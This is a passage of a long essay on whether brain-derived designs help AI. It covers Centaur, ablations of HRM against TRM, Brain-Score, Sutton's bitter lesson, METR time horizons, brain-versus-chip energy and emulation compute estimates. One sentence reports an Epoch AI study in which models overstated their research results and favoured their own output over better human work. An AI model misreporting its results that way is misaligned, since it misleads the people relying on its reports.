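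Orr and colleagues object that Centaur could learn almost any regular pattern, including ones that Soar or ACT-R would rule out. They add that it has 7,000 weights for every choice in its data. That figure is misleading because training changed only about ten weights per choice, but the main objection stands. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) similarly argues that Centaur does the same task 160 times, because it only reads a story about a participant and predicts what comes next.

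Centaur may be most useful for finding theories. Binz and colleagues studied how people choose between two products using ratings from four experts. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the best expert to break ties. The researchers programmed this rule and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but the rule didn't. In these cases, people had followed a better expert against the majority. A revised rule that blends the two strategies fitted the data as well as Centaur and is easy to understand. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) addresses a harder problem, predicting someone's behaviour in one experiment from their behaviour in another.

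### Criteria for choosing

A theory is definite enough to program if two people working from it separately would write programs that behave alike. Temporal-difference learning and ACT-R's memory equation pass this test. Global workspace theory passes only for its overall structure, because each programmer has to invent a way to score the contents that compete to enter the workspace.

A theory of cognition can come with working code and still be wrong about people. *Creating Intelligence* (Overmann, 2026) proposes that the brain stores sets of active neurons and retrieves them from partial matches, and it provides a working program. Overmann takes the brevity of the core algorithm, about 50 lines, as a strong sign of biological plausibility, but many short programs have nothing to do with brains. To show that the theory holds for humans, researchers would need a successful prediction that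 could easily have failed and that rival theories don't make. Whether the theory is true of people matters most when the machine has to understand them or take its ethics from a model of their judgement, and least when it only has to be capable.

A theory is useful in a machine if it provides something the builder could not get more easily another way.

| Theory | Definite enough to program? | Supported in humans? | Useful in a machine? |
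|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive architectures | Yes, once someone supplies the knowledge | Well, for memory and timing | For organising memory and control |
| Global workspace | In outline | In part | Promising for combining senses |
| Predictive processing and active inference | Particular models only | In part, with rival explanations | In small games so far |
| Thousand Brains | Yes, for recognising objects | Weakly | For learning objects continually |
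| Temporal-difference learning | Yes | Well, for part of reward learning | Yes, given a suitable reward |
| Built-in knowledge | Yes, in narrow domains | Fairly well in infants | Yes, though learning may replace it |

A project aimed at general capability could reasonably start with temporal-difference learning and a learned world model, then add a global workspace or built-in knowledge of objects if they improve results. A project that needs to predict human mistakes has better reason to start with ACT-R, and could use Centaur to find the human choices that its ACT-R model fails to predict.

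## Testing whether the brain-derived part does the work

A team can build a system around an idea from neuroscience, get good results and still be wrong about why it works. The system also contains ordinary network layers, training data and engineering choices, any of which could explain the results. Four tests help to separate these causes, starting with the one that takes the least work.

1. Trace the idea. Find out whether the designers took it from neuroscience or whether someone noticed the resemblance afterwards.
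2. Remove the component and measure the loss. This is an ablation. The team should retrain the system after removing the part, because a network that learned with a part will often fail without it, even if it could have learned to manage.
3. Compare the system with an ordinary network that has the same number of weights, the same data and the same computing budget, and that someone has tuned with equal care.
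4. Test it on new data that the designers have never seen.

Tracing shows whether neuroscience helped people find an idea, while the other tests show whether the idea helps the machine. Neuroscience can lead people to an idea that doesn't help the machine, and an idea that does help can come from elsewhere.

The team should also decide in advance what would count as failure. Etter suggests that when a feature of the brain fails to improve an AI model, the reason is often that we don't yet understand the biology. That may be true, but explaining every failure this way while crediting the brain with every success makes the approach impossible to test.

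### The usual list of borrowed ideas

In a 2017 review in *Neuron*, Demis Hassabis and colleagues at DeepMind argued that deep learning and reinforcement learning both grew out of neuroscience, and that AI researchers had kept drawing on the field, sometimes without acknowledging it. Their examples include convolutional networks, experience replay, attention and dropout. *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, an opposing essay in The Transmitter, agrees that neuroscience contributed to several of these methods but argues that AI has since developed independently of it.

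Convolutional networks have the best claim to owe their success to a design taken from the brain. Kunihiko Fukushima based his neocognitron of 1980 on Hubel and Wiesel's recordings from cats, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a practical network of this kind to read handwritten digits. Fukushima got the idea of layers of detectors, each responding to one small patch of the image, from the recordings. But he also made the detectors in a layer identical copies of one another, shifted to different places, which Hubel and Wiesel had not found. In their 1959 paper, the patches that cells responded to varied in shape and ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across. They later showed that the patches grow larger away from the centre of gaze.

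Using copies of one detector throughout a layer greatly reduces the number of weights that training has to set. If a layer has 576 detectors, each looking at a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, training has to set 576 × 25 = 14,400 weights when every detector has its own, but only 25 when they are all copies. Etter describes the use of convolutions as directly inspired by the visual system. That is right about the small patches and the layers, but the reduction in weights came from assuming that all the detectors are identical, which contradicted the recordings.

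The history of experience replay is less clear. A system with replay stores its past experiences and learns from them again later. Animals seem to do something similar when cells in the hippocampus repeat earlier patterns of activity during rest. Long-Ji Lin introduced the method in 1992 because he thought it wasteful to use each experience once and throw it away. Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton published their best-known recordings of replay in sleeping rats two years later. But the Picower Institute, where Wilson works, reports that DeepMind's Matthew Botvinick said a paper on replay from Wilson's laboratory had directly influenced how programmers design learning algorithms. Neuroscience probably did not supply the method, but it may have encouraged DeepMind to use it in its Atari system.

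Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each step of training, so the network can't depend too heavily on any one unit. Hassabis and colleagues trace it to the randomness with which neurons fire, while The Transmitter's essay traces it to synapses that fail to transmit. Because these are different pieces of biology, at least one of the links was probably made after dropout was invented. In their full 2014 paper on dropout, Nitish Srivastava, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues compare it to sexual reproduction, which breaks up sets of genes that work only together.

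Attention, the central operation in a transformer (the kind of network behind large language models), shares little more than a name with the brain's attention. As The Transmitter explains, it scores how strongly every pair of words in a text is related, whereas psychologists use the word for selecting some information over the rest according to expectations or will. The arithmetic is also unlike a neuron's. An ordinary layer multiplies its input *x* by fixed weights *W*. Attention first turns the words at positions *i* and *j* into two new sets of numbers, and then multiplies those together:

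ordinary layer: *y* = *Wx*

attention: score(*i*, *j*) = (*W*₁*x*ᵢ) · (*W*₂*x*ⱼ)

Both factors in the second product are patterns of activity, and it is hard to see how neurons would multiply one by the other. In 2023 Leo Kozachkov and colleagues proposed that astrocytes, cells that surround synapses, could help perform this multiplication. This may be a good hypothesis about the brain, but it came six years after the transformer, so it could not have inspired the design. In *The promise of NeuroAI*, Murray claims that neuroscientists discovered the attention mechanism first and computer scientists rediscovered it. Even if he is right, computer scientists who rediscovered the mechanism did not borrow it from neuroscience.

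A match between a method and the brain still has some value when it is found after the method was built. If engineers and evolution arrived at the same procedure separately, as seems to have happened with temporal-difference learning and dopamine, the procedure probably solves a real problem well. Hassabis and colleagues count this validation, along with inspiration, as a benefit of neuroscience. It can help builders choose among existing methods, but it isn't evidence that studying the brain will produce the next one.

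### Counting citations

These cases cover only a handful of famous ideas. In The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), Renato Duarte of the University of Coimbra used citations to study the exchange between the two fields as a whole. He found a connection that is real and growing, but narrow. Neuroscientists mostly borrow tools from AI, and much of what AI researchers borrow from neuroscience is classical concepts. He concludes that surprisingly little of the actual machinery behind AI's recent achievements comes from neuroscience.

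Two commentaries in The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* series argue that this understates neuroscience's influence. Kimberly Stachenfeld, a neuroscientist at Google DeepMind, notes that the absolute number of AI papers drawing on neuroscience is rising, and that many design choices in current systems parallel supposed properties of the brain. The number is relevant, but these papers could still be a falling share of all AI papers, because AI researchers publish far more than they used to. The parallels are weaker evidence, since attention and dropout also have parallels in the brain. The other commentary recommends following the people who carried ideas between the fields. This seems a sensible correction, because someone trained in neuroscience or psychology can use an idea from that field without citing anyone. Hassabis has a doctorate in neuroscience, and Hinton's first degree was in experimental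 psychology.

Citations can also overstate neuroscience's influence, because a paper that mentions Hubel and Wiesel in its opening paragraph adds to the count even if nothing in the system depends on their work. Nor can counting past influence settle how useful neuroscience will be to AI later. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), an interview with David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who has worked at Google Brain and Meta, presents AI as more likely to help neuroscience than the reverse in the short term, but leaves open the possibility that AI researchers have more to learn from the brain in the long term.

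### What an ablation can show

Experience replay has a doubtful pedigree, but it passes an ablation easily. When DeepMind published its Atari system in *Nature* in 2015, the team also trained versions without replay and versions without a "target network", an older copy of the network that keeps the learning targets steady. On the game Breakout, the scores were:

| | With target network | Without target network |
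|---|---|---|
| With replay | 317 | 241 |
| Without replay | 10 | 3 |

Replay adds 307 points with the target network and 238 without it. The target network adds 76 points with replay but only 7 without it. A team that had tested the target network without replay would have thought it nearly useless, so parts that may depend on each other are worth testing in combination.

Replay contributes a lot to the performance of DeepMind's system, but the table doesn't show that it helps because it resembles the hippocampus. The system drew old experiences at random, mainly because successive frames of a game are so alike that learning from them in order is unstable. Rats, by contrast, often replay a route in sequence. In 2016 another DeepMind team solved the same problem without replay, by running many copies of a game at once. Replay therefore helps for a statistical reason that an engineer could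 have found without studying rats.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025 Guan Wang and colleagues at the company Sapient Intelligence released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). They presented it as modelled on three features of the brain: a hierarchy of regions, different timescales at different levels, and feedback between them. HRM has two connected modules. The fast one updates several times while the slow one stays fixed, then the slow one uses the result to update once, and the cycle repeats. At the end of a pass the model produces an answer. It can then revise the answer by starting another pass from where it left off, up to 16 times.

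In each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in a pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Wang and colleagues reported that HRM, which has only 27 million weights, solved 40.3 per cent of these puzzles. OpenAI's far larger o3-mini-high solved 34.5 per cent. Many readers took HRM's result as a success for brain-like design.

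The ARC Prize team, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, retested HRM in August 2025. HRM scored 32 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles that the team keeps hidden from developers, which is still impressive for such a small model, and 2 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The team then reproduced the original result on the 400 public puzzles, at about 41 per cent, and changed one thing at a time.

| Change | Result on the public puzzles |
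|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| Allow two passes instead of one | 13 points higher |
| Allow eight passes instead of one | About double |
| Train only on the worked examples from the test puzzles, leaving out all other puzzles | 31 per cent instead of 41 |
| Make 30 altered copies of each puzzle for training, instead of 1,000 | Within about 4 points of the best score |

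The two modules that made HRM look like a brain contributed little to its performance. Even the 5-point advantage over the transformer may overstate their contribution. The transformer had as many weights as HRM but used less computing power, and nobody had tuned it. A score near 40 per cent on 400 puzzles also has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a 5-point gap between two single runs isn't very reliable. Most of the performance came from revising the answer repeatedly, especially during training, and from practising on altered copies of the puzzles. HRM also learned mainly from the worked examples of the puzzles it would be tested on. The rules allow this, but it means that "reasoning" overstates what the model learned.

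In October 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which drops the brain analogy altogether. TRM has one small network where HRM has two. It keeps two sets of numbers as it works, which she describes as the current answer and the notes that led to it.

| | HRM | TRM |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 27 million | 7 million |
| ARC-AGI-1, public puzzles | 40.3% | 44.6% |
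| ARC-AGI-1, hidden puzzles | 32% | 40% |
| ARC-AGI-2, hidden puzzles | 2% | 6% |
| Mazes | 74.5% | 85.3% |
| Very hard sudoku | 55.0% | 87.4% (a version with 5 million weights) |

Her ablations on sudoku explain much of the difference. Giving TRM two separate networks, as in HRM, lowered its score from 87.4 to 82.4 per cent. Merging the answer and the notes into one set of numbers lowered it to 71.9, so HRM's division into two was useful, though not as a cortical hierarchy. Restoring HRM's learning shortcut, which corrects only the last steps of the calculation, caused the largest loss, lowering the score to 56.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues had recommended the shortcut partly because it is more biologically plausible than tracing errors back through every step.

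Large language models have since done far better than either system on these puzzles, but this doesn't affect the comparison between the two. A defender of HRM could fairly reply that neuroscience led its makers to a network that repeatedly revises its own answers, and that TRM kept this idea. That would make neuroscience a useful source of ideas to try, but it would not justify keeping the modules once a simpler design does better, or give any reason to expect that adding more brain-derived features will raise the score.

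### Feedback, spikes and memory for old tasks

Some brain-derived components do make a difference. In *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences during audiovisual integration*, Tugsbayar and colleagues (2026) gave networks feedback like that in the cortex, where signals from higher layers turn the responses of lower ones up or down. The feedback made otherwise identical networks behave differently when combining sight and sound. A network with connections based on the human brain came to favour vision flexibly, much as people do.

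Because the networks were otherwise identical, we can attribute the difference to the feedback. But the experiment shows a change in behaviour, not an increase in ability, so it matters much more to someone who wants a machine to perceive as people do than to someone who only wants correct answers.

Many other successful brain-inspired methods only roughly match standard ones. Biological neurons generally either excite their targets or inhibit them, whereas a unit in an artificial network can do both. Etter reports that networks that obey the biological rule can learn as efficiently as ordinary ones, as long as the inhibition also keeps the activity centred and on a standard scale. Similarly, some researchers have replaced backpropagation with learning rules that a brain could plausibly use, and one of these rules comes close to backpropagation's accuracy on ImageNet. These results are valuable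 to neuroscience because they show that the brain could train deep networks despite its constraints, but they give an engineer no reason to switch. Etter also notes that one such rule, fixed-weight difference target propagation, often does better than the version it simplifies, but both are brain-like rules, and the comparison that matters to an engineer is with backpropagation.

Spiking networks are harder to judge because their advocates usually promise efficiency rather than accuracy. Their units work like the leaky integrate-and-fire neurons in the fly models. This makes them difficult to train with backpropagation, because a slight change to a weight usually doesn't change whether a unit fires. Programmers get around this by treating the threshold as a smooth slope, but only when calculating corrections to the weights. So a typical spiking network uses signals like the brain's but doesn't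 learn the way the brain does.

In 2021 Nicolas Perez-Nieves and colleagues tested the effect of a single biological detail in spiking networks. Real neurons differ in how quickly their voltage leaks away, but programmers usually give every unit the same rate. When the researchers let the rates vary and trained them, accuracy on recordings of spoken words rose by roughly ten percentage points, while accuracy on images with little information in their timing hardly changed. This pattern is convincing because it is what we would expect if varied leak rates help a network process timing. But the study compared spiking networks only with each other, so it doesn't show that they work better than networks without spikes.

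Mihai Petrovici argues in The Transmitter's *How neuromorphic computing could improve AI* (2026) that neuromorphic hardware can make AI faster and reduce its energy use. A spike is a one-bit message that a unit sends only occasionally, but engineers can also make ordinary networks send short, infrequent messages. To credit the gains to spikes, a team would need to compare a spiking network with an ordinary network compressed in this way. If the spiking network beats only an uncompressed one, the saving may come from the compression rather than from any similarity to neurons.

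Continual learning, which means learning new tasks without losing old ones, has produced a good example of a component that passes one test and fails the next. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind drew on evidence that the brain protects synapses that matter for existing skills. After a network has learned task A, their method measures how important each weight *θ* was to it, calls this *F*, and then trains on task B with a penalty for moving:

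total error = error on B + Σ (*λ*/2) × *F*ᵢ × (*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ᵢ,ₐ)²

Here *θ*ᵢ,ₐ is the value the weight had after task A and *λ* sets how much the old task counts. If *λ* is 2, moving a weight by 0.5 adds 2.5 to the penalty when its importance is 10, but only 0.025 when its importance is 0.1. The network therefore learns task B mostly by changing weights that matter little for task A. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared this with a penalty that protected every weight equally. The equal penalty kept the old skills but left the network too rigid to learn new ones well, so the advantage came from protecting weights selectively.

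Two years later Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias tested the method under a harder condition. Their network learned the ten digits two at a time, then had to identify each digit from all ten without being told which pair it belonged to. Selective protection scored 20 per cent, the same as no protection. A network that generated imitations of earlier digits and rehearsed them scored about 91 per cent. Rehearsal also has a counterpart in the brain, and in 2020 the same researchers and a colleague made it work on harder images by adding further features from neuroscience. But a plainer method that kept some of the old images scored about 95 per cent on the digits. A builder would have reason to prefer the brain-like version mainly where storing old data is impossible or forbidden.

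### Scores for resembling a brain

Wang and colleagues also offered a comparison with the mouse cortex as evidence for HRM. After training, activity in HRM's slow module varied in about three times as many independent ways as activity in its fast module, while an untrained HRM showed almost no difference. The corresponding ratio between higher and lower areas of the mouse cortex is about 2.25. The resemblance may be genuine, but a model without the two modules scored higher, so a design's resemblance to the brain and its usefulness in a machine need to be tested separately.

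Brain-Score, which Martin Schrimpf, James DiCarlo and colleagues introduced in 2018, turns likeness into a ranking. For vision, it works roughly like this:

1. Show the same photographs to a monkey and to an artificial network, and record the responses of both.
2. On some of the photographs, find the weighted mixture of the network's units that best predicts each of the monkey's neurons.
3. Use that mixture to predict the neuron's responses to the remaining photographs, and correlate the predictions with the recordings.
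4. Divide by the neuron's own consistency, since no model can predict noise. A correlation of 0.5 for a neuron with a ceiling of 0.8 gives 0.63.
5. Combine the results across neurons and brain areas, along with a comparison of the mistakes that the network and people make.

Because this test uses new data, a network can't pass it by memorising recordings. The results still call for caution, because the mixture fitted in the second step, like the trained connecting parts in the digital sphinx, can make up for much that the network lacks. Chengxu Zhuang and colleagues reported in 2021 that, in the earliest visual areas, networks trained on images predicted neurons' responses only slightly better than an untrained network did.

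Jeffrey Bowers, who tested Centaur's memory for digits, made a more basic objection with his colleagues in 2022. A model can predict brain activity well without working the way the brain does, because features of the world tend to occur together. Suppose every boat in a set of photographs is on blue water. A model unit that responds to blue will then predict a neuron that responds to the shape of a hull almost perfectly, even on new photographs of the same kind. Telling the two apart would take a photograph that breaks the pattern, such as a boat on grass. Bowers and colleagues therefore want researchers to stop relying on large collections of natural images and run controlled experiments that change one feature at a time, as psychologists do.

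This worry has some experimental support. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people and neural networks pictures of a cat's outline filled with an elephant's skin. People identified the animal as a cat, but standard networks, of the kind that predicted neurons' activity well at the time, usually classified it as an elephant.

DiCarlo and colleagues replied that the critics should turn such experiments into further benchmarks, so that everyone can run every model on them. This is reasonable, though in saying it they conceded that the photographs weren't enough. It also leaves a problem for anyone who wants to use the score to choose a design, because a high score is little evidence that a brain-derived part is responsible for it. In 2024 Colin Conwell and colleagues compared more than 200 networks with scans of people's visual cortex. Other things being equal, convolutional networks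 and transformers predicted the scans about equally well, although only convolutional networks borrowed their layout from the visual system. The images a network had learned from made more difference.

Neuroscientists are now having the same argument about much larger models. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether foundation models that predict brain responses will help anyone understand how brains work. Controlled tests continue to find differences between brains and AI networks. According to Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026), primate brains shift their spatial coordinates during an optical illusion and AI vision networks do not. The researchers attribute this to computations that depend on what the animal has just seen, which a benchmark of separate photographs does not test.

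## Comparing cost, speed and results with AI built without the brain

An ablation can show whether a brain-derived part helps the system that contains it. Someone choosing between routes also needs to know whether that system can compete with AI built with little input from neuroscience.

### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case against building in what people know about minds. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, describes a sequence that he thinks AI researchers have repeated for seventy years:

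1. They build their own understanding of a problem into a program.
2. This helps at first, and they find it satisfying.
3. Progress levels off, because the built-in knowledge makes it harder to use more computing power.
4. A more general method, based on search or learning, overtakes the program once computing is cheap enough.

In 1997, a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

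Sutton concludes that builders should leave out even simple ideas about space, objects and other agents, and put in only methods that can discover such things. This counts directly against Soar's hand-written rules and built-in knowledge of objects, but not against a learning rule, which contains no facts about chess or mugs. Sutton's own temporal-difference learning drew on psychologists' theories of how animals learn. So someone who accepts the bitter lesson can still look for the brain's learning algorithm, as Byrnes recommends.

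That reply is sound, but the lesson also requires a method to keep improving as computing power grows. Backpropagation does this, partly because it consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, which modern chips do very fast. Nobody has shown that a plasticity rule taken from the brain improves in the same way. Methods and knowledge are also hard to separate. For example, Sutton mentions that modern vision networks still use convolution, which builds in an assumption about images.

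In *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, Patel asked Sutton whether language models follow his lesson. Sutton said they use enormous computing power but are also built with a great deal of human knowledge, and that he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Patel suggested that a language model could be the starting point for such learning. Sutton agreed that this is possible in principle, but said researchers who start from human knowledge always get locked into it.

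Reinforcement learning has produced large gains in language models' programming and mathematics, so the evidence in those fields favours Patel so far. Sutton replies that mathematics has known rules, whereas an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls language models a scientific breakthrough but estimates that the skilful use of language is only 20 to 25 per cent of intelligence. He objects mainly that their weights stop changing once people start using them. He treats animal learning as an inspiration and not a constraint, so his view gives little support to emulation either.

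### What these models can do, and what they do badly

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on mostly software tasks. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and it now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

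METR's estimate of how fast time horizons double is more reliable than its estimate of their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, while a systematic error in the human task times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A 27-hour horizon could therefore be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Real work is also messier than test tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google, both at 80 per cent success. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

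AI built without the brain has produced clear results in mathematics. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In December another internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, and a computer can check its proof of the main result.

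Paid work has been harder for AI agents, though they are improving at it too. The Remote Labor Index measures how often they complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

The weaknesses appear mainly in work that can't be checked automatically. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had recently sped up mostly in programming and mathematics. Its October 2026 study *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, one achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and the other 2 per cent, and both overstated their results. In November, Epoch gave six models tasks from its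 own work, and none met its standard for employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts, struggled to pick out the main findings and preferred their own output to better human work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the results useful.

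### Whether a design from the brain would fix the weaknesses

The best candidate is learning on the job, which brains do and language models mostly don't, though Khurram Javed, Sutton's collaborator, points out that the company Cursor updates one of its coding models with data from its users. Working out the brain's plasticity rules might show how to learn from a single example without damaging what was learned before.

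Engineers are also working on continual learning without brain measurements. Sutton and Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, in 2026 to build agents that learn continually. They want the network to adjust each weight's learning speed separately, so that most weights hardly change when something new arrives. This resembles the selective protection of synapses that DeepMind borrowed from neuroscience in 2017, but Oak Lab can develop it by testing networks alone. They also keep adding random units, because a network gradually loses the variety it started with.

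The case is weaker for poor judgement. No theory of cognition precise enough to program explains how a scientist chooses a promising question or notices which result matters. A more likely cause is the training, since reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. People learn judgement even from slow and ambiguous feedback, but nobody knows how the brain does this. People also overstate results and prefer their own work, so a faithful copy of a brain would presumably do the same.

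A brain-based project also has to fix a weakness before ordinary methods do. The failure rate of AI agents on freelance projects fell from 97 per cent to under 60 per cent in thirteen months, although the earlier figure could have looked like evidence that something was missing from their design.

### Energy and words

The brain's efficiency is a better argument for studying it. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Over twenty years, that comes to

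20 watts × 20 years × 8,766 hours a year ≈ 3.5 megawatt-hours

AI companies rarely publish comparable figures for their strongest models, but Meta did for the largest version of Llama 3.1 in 2024. Training took 30.84 million hours of chip time, on chips that draw up to 700 watts:

30.84 million hours × 700 watts ≈ 21,600 megawatt-hours

So training used about 6,200 times as much energy as a brain uses while growing up, not counting cooling. The difference in text is larger. Alex Warstadt and colleagues, who run a competition called BabyLM for models trained on little text, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Llama 3.1 trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 11 trillion words, about 110,000 times as many.

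Both comparisons are incomplete. The brain's 20-watt figure excludes the energy used by the rest of the body and by parents and teachers. Every person has to learn from the beginning, but one trained model can serve millions of people. If Llama did the work of more than 6,200 people, its training would have used less energy per person replaced than a brain uses.

The largest omission from the 3.5 megawatt-hours is evolution's trial and error. Evolution could have supplied assumptions that let a child learn from much less text, but not the missing text itself, because the genome holds less than a gigabyte and 15 trillion tokens take up tens of terabytes. Children also learn from seeing, touching and talking to people, though sight can't be the whole explanation, since children born blind learn to speak.

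Language models may train on more text than a person encounters partly because they are expected to know more. In the first BabyLM competition, the best entries trained on at most 100 million words, yet they outperformed some models trained on trillions of words on tests of language. These entries were fairly ordinary transformers, but they lacked the wide knowledge of law, medicine and programming that larger models get from their training text and that no single person has.

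The brain's energy advantage can disappear in everyday use. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines. A brain uses that much in 43 seconds, and most people take longer than that to write a careful answer. Longer AI tasks use far more energy, so the brain's efficiency matters most for agents that work or learn continuously and for robots that carry their own batteries.

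### The computing budget of one human emulation

Copying a brain onto ordinary chips loses its efficiency. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a moderately detailed scenario in which each neuron has five sections with their own voltages, and synapses strengthen or weaken briefly with use. Suppose the brain has 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, and the program updates them 10,000 times per simulated second. At about 345 operations per neuron and 8 per synapse for each update, the total is

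neurons: 8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 345 × 10⁴ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

synapses: 1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 8 × 10⁴ ≈ 1.36 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

total: about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, does about 67 × 10¹² ordinary operations a second. Dividing one by the other gives 209,000 chips.

This number depends heavily on the assumptions. Zanichelli and colleagues assume less precise arithmetic and base their comparison on a cluster of 100,000 chips with a theoretical peak of over 10²⁰ operations a second, or 10¹⁵ per chip. At that rate, 14,000 chips would be enough. But chips reach that rate only when they multiply large, dense tables of numbers, which suits language models much better than the scattered connections of a brain. The result also depends on the number of synapses. The first calculation gives 124,000 chips for 100 trillion synapses and 721,000 for 600 trillion.

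Reading memory limits a brain simulation more than arithmetic does. If each synapse needs four numbers of four bytes each, the whole brain needs 2.7 petabytes, and a program that updates every synapse at every step has to read all of it 10,000 times a second. Most of these reads are wasted, because a typical neuron fires only about once a second. An event-driven program saves work by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives.

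| | One chip supplies | Chips needed, updating everything at every step | Chips needed, updating synapses only at spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67 × 10¹² operations a second | 209,000 | About 5,000 |
| Reading from memory | 3 × 10¹² bytes a second | 9 million | About 1,000, and several times more in practice |
| Holding the brain in memory | 80 × 10⁹ bytes | 34,000 | 34,000 |

With the event-driven program, the number of chips depends on how much data each can hold. On the numbers above, the program can cut the arithmetic by less than a factor of 50, because the neurons still update at every step and those updates make up 2 per cent of the original work. Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate of several orders of magnitude, even in the five-section scenario, is therefore too optimistic.

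Better chips will help less than people might expect, because memory and the links between chips are improving more slowly than arithmetic. Peak arithmetic speed has grown about threefold every two years, compared with 1.6-fold for memory and 1.4-fold for the links. If this continues for ten years, arithmetic will be 243 times as fast, memory 10 times and the links 5 times. Slow links are already a problem. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2024 simulation at Fudan University that ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips. Each simulated second took two minutes to run, mainly because of delays in passing messages between chips.

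At 700 watts each, 34,000 chips would draw 24 megawatts, as much as 1.2 million human brains. The emulated person couldn't form new memories, because the scenario leaves out long-term plasticity. Adding it would take more computer memory for every synapse. If a faithful copy needs much finer detail, all these figures are far too low. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates ran from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second, depending on the level of detail.

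### Which is likely to come first

MxSchons GmbH's *Press & Media*, which summarises Zanichelli and colleagues' findings, identifies experimental data as the bottleneck for emulation. Computing power isn't holding it back today. Schons, who led that project, has given rough dates for the work. The Allen Institute, where one of his co-authors works, likewise estimates that human emulation is a few decades away.

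| Milestone | Estimated date | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval zebrafish emulation | 2029 to 2034 | Needs about $100 million and better recordings |
| Mouse emulation | The 2030s, for about $1 billion | Could take ten years longer and cost ten times as much |
| Human emulation | The late 2040s, for tens of billions of dollars | Could take 20 to 50 years longer |
| AI that does every task better and more cheaply than people | Even chance by 2047, in a 2023 survey of AI researchers | A year earlier, a similar survey had said 2060 |
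| AGI, in the *AI 2027* scenario | 2027 | Assumes much longer task horizons than OpenAI and Google see in their own work |

The survey, by Katja Grace and colleagues, used a stricter definition than what most people mean by AGI, and the researchers answered it before most of the progress described above. So AGI will probably arrive well before a human emulation, even if the most aggressive forecasts are wrong. AGI might then speed up emulation, but Schons doubts it would speed up every stage, because growing, preserving and imaging tissue takes time that more thinking can't eliminate. He also expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so an emulation that preserves one person's memories will probably take longer.

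### Money moving towards the brain

Some investors are still funding neuroscience-based AI. Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish* (2026) reports that Flourish, a start-up whose backers include Jeff Bezos and Alphabet's venture arm, raised $500 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Flourish has not yet shown a working system, but it plans to map real neurons and their connections, find the brain's "core algorithm" and build an AI that runs on 20 to 50 watts.

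A power target means little unless the plan also states what the machine will do, because a laptop can already run a small language model on about that much power. The plan also works only if there is one core algorithm and researchers can find it from maps of the brain's connections. Those maps leave out the plasticity rules, where a learning algorithm is most likely to be.

The Astera Institute, a nonprofit founded by the software entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, funds neuroscience as well as AGI research. Doris Tsao, who studies how the brain represents faces and objects, leads its neuroscience program, which promises to explain how the brain produces perception and intelligence. That is more modest than promising a product, and the work could be valuable even if it never improves an AI system.

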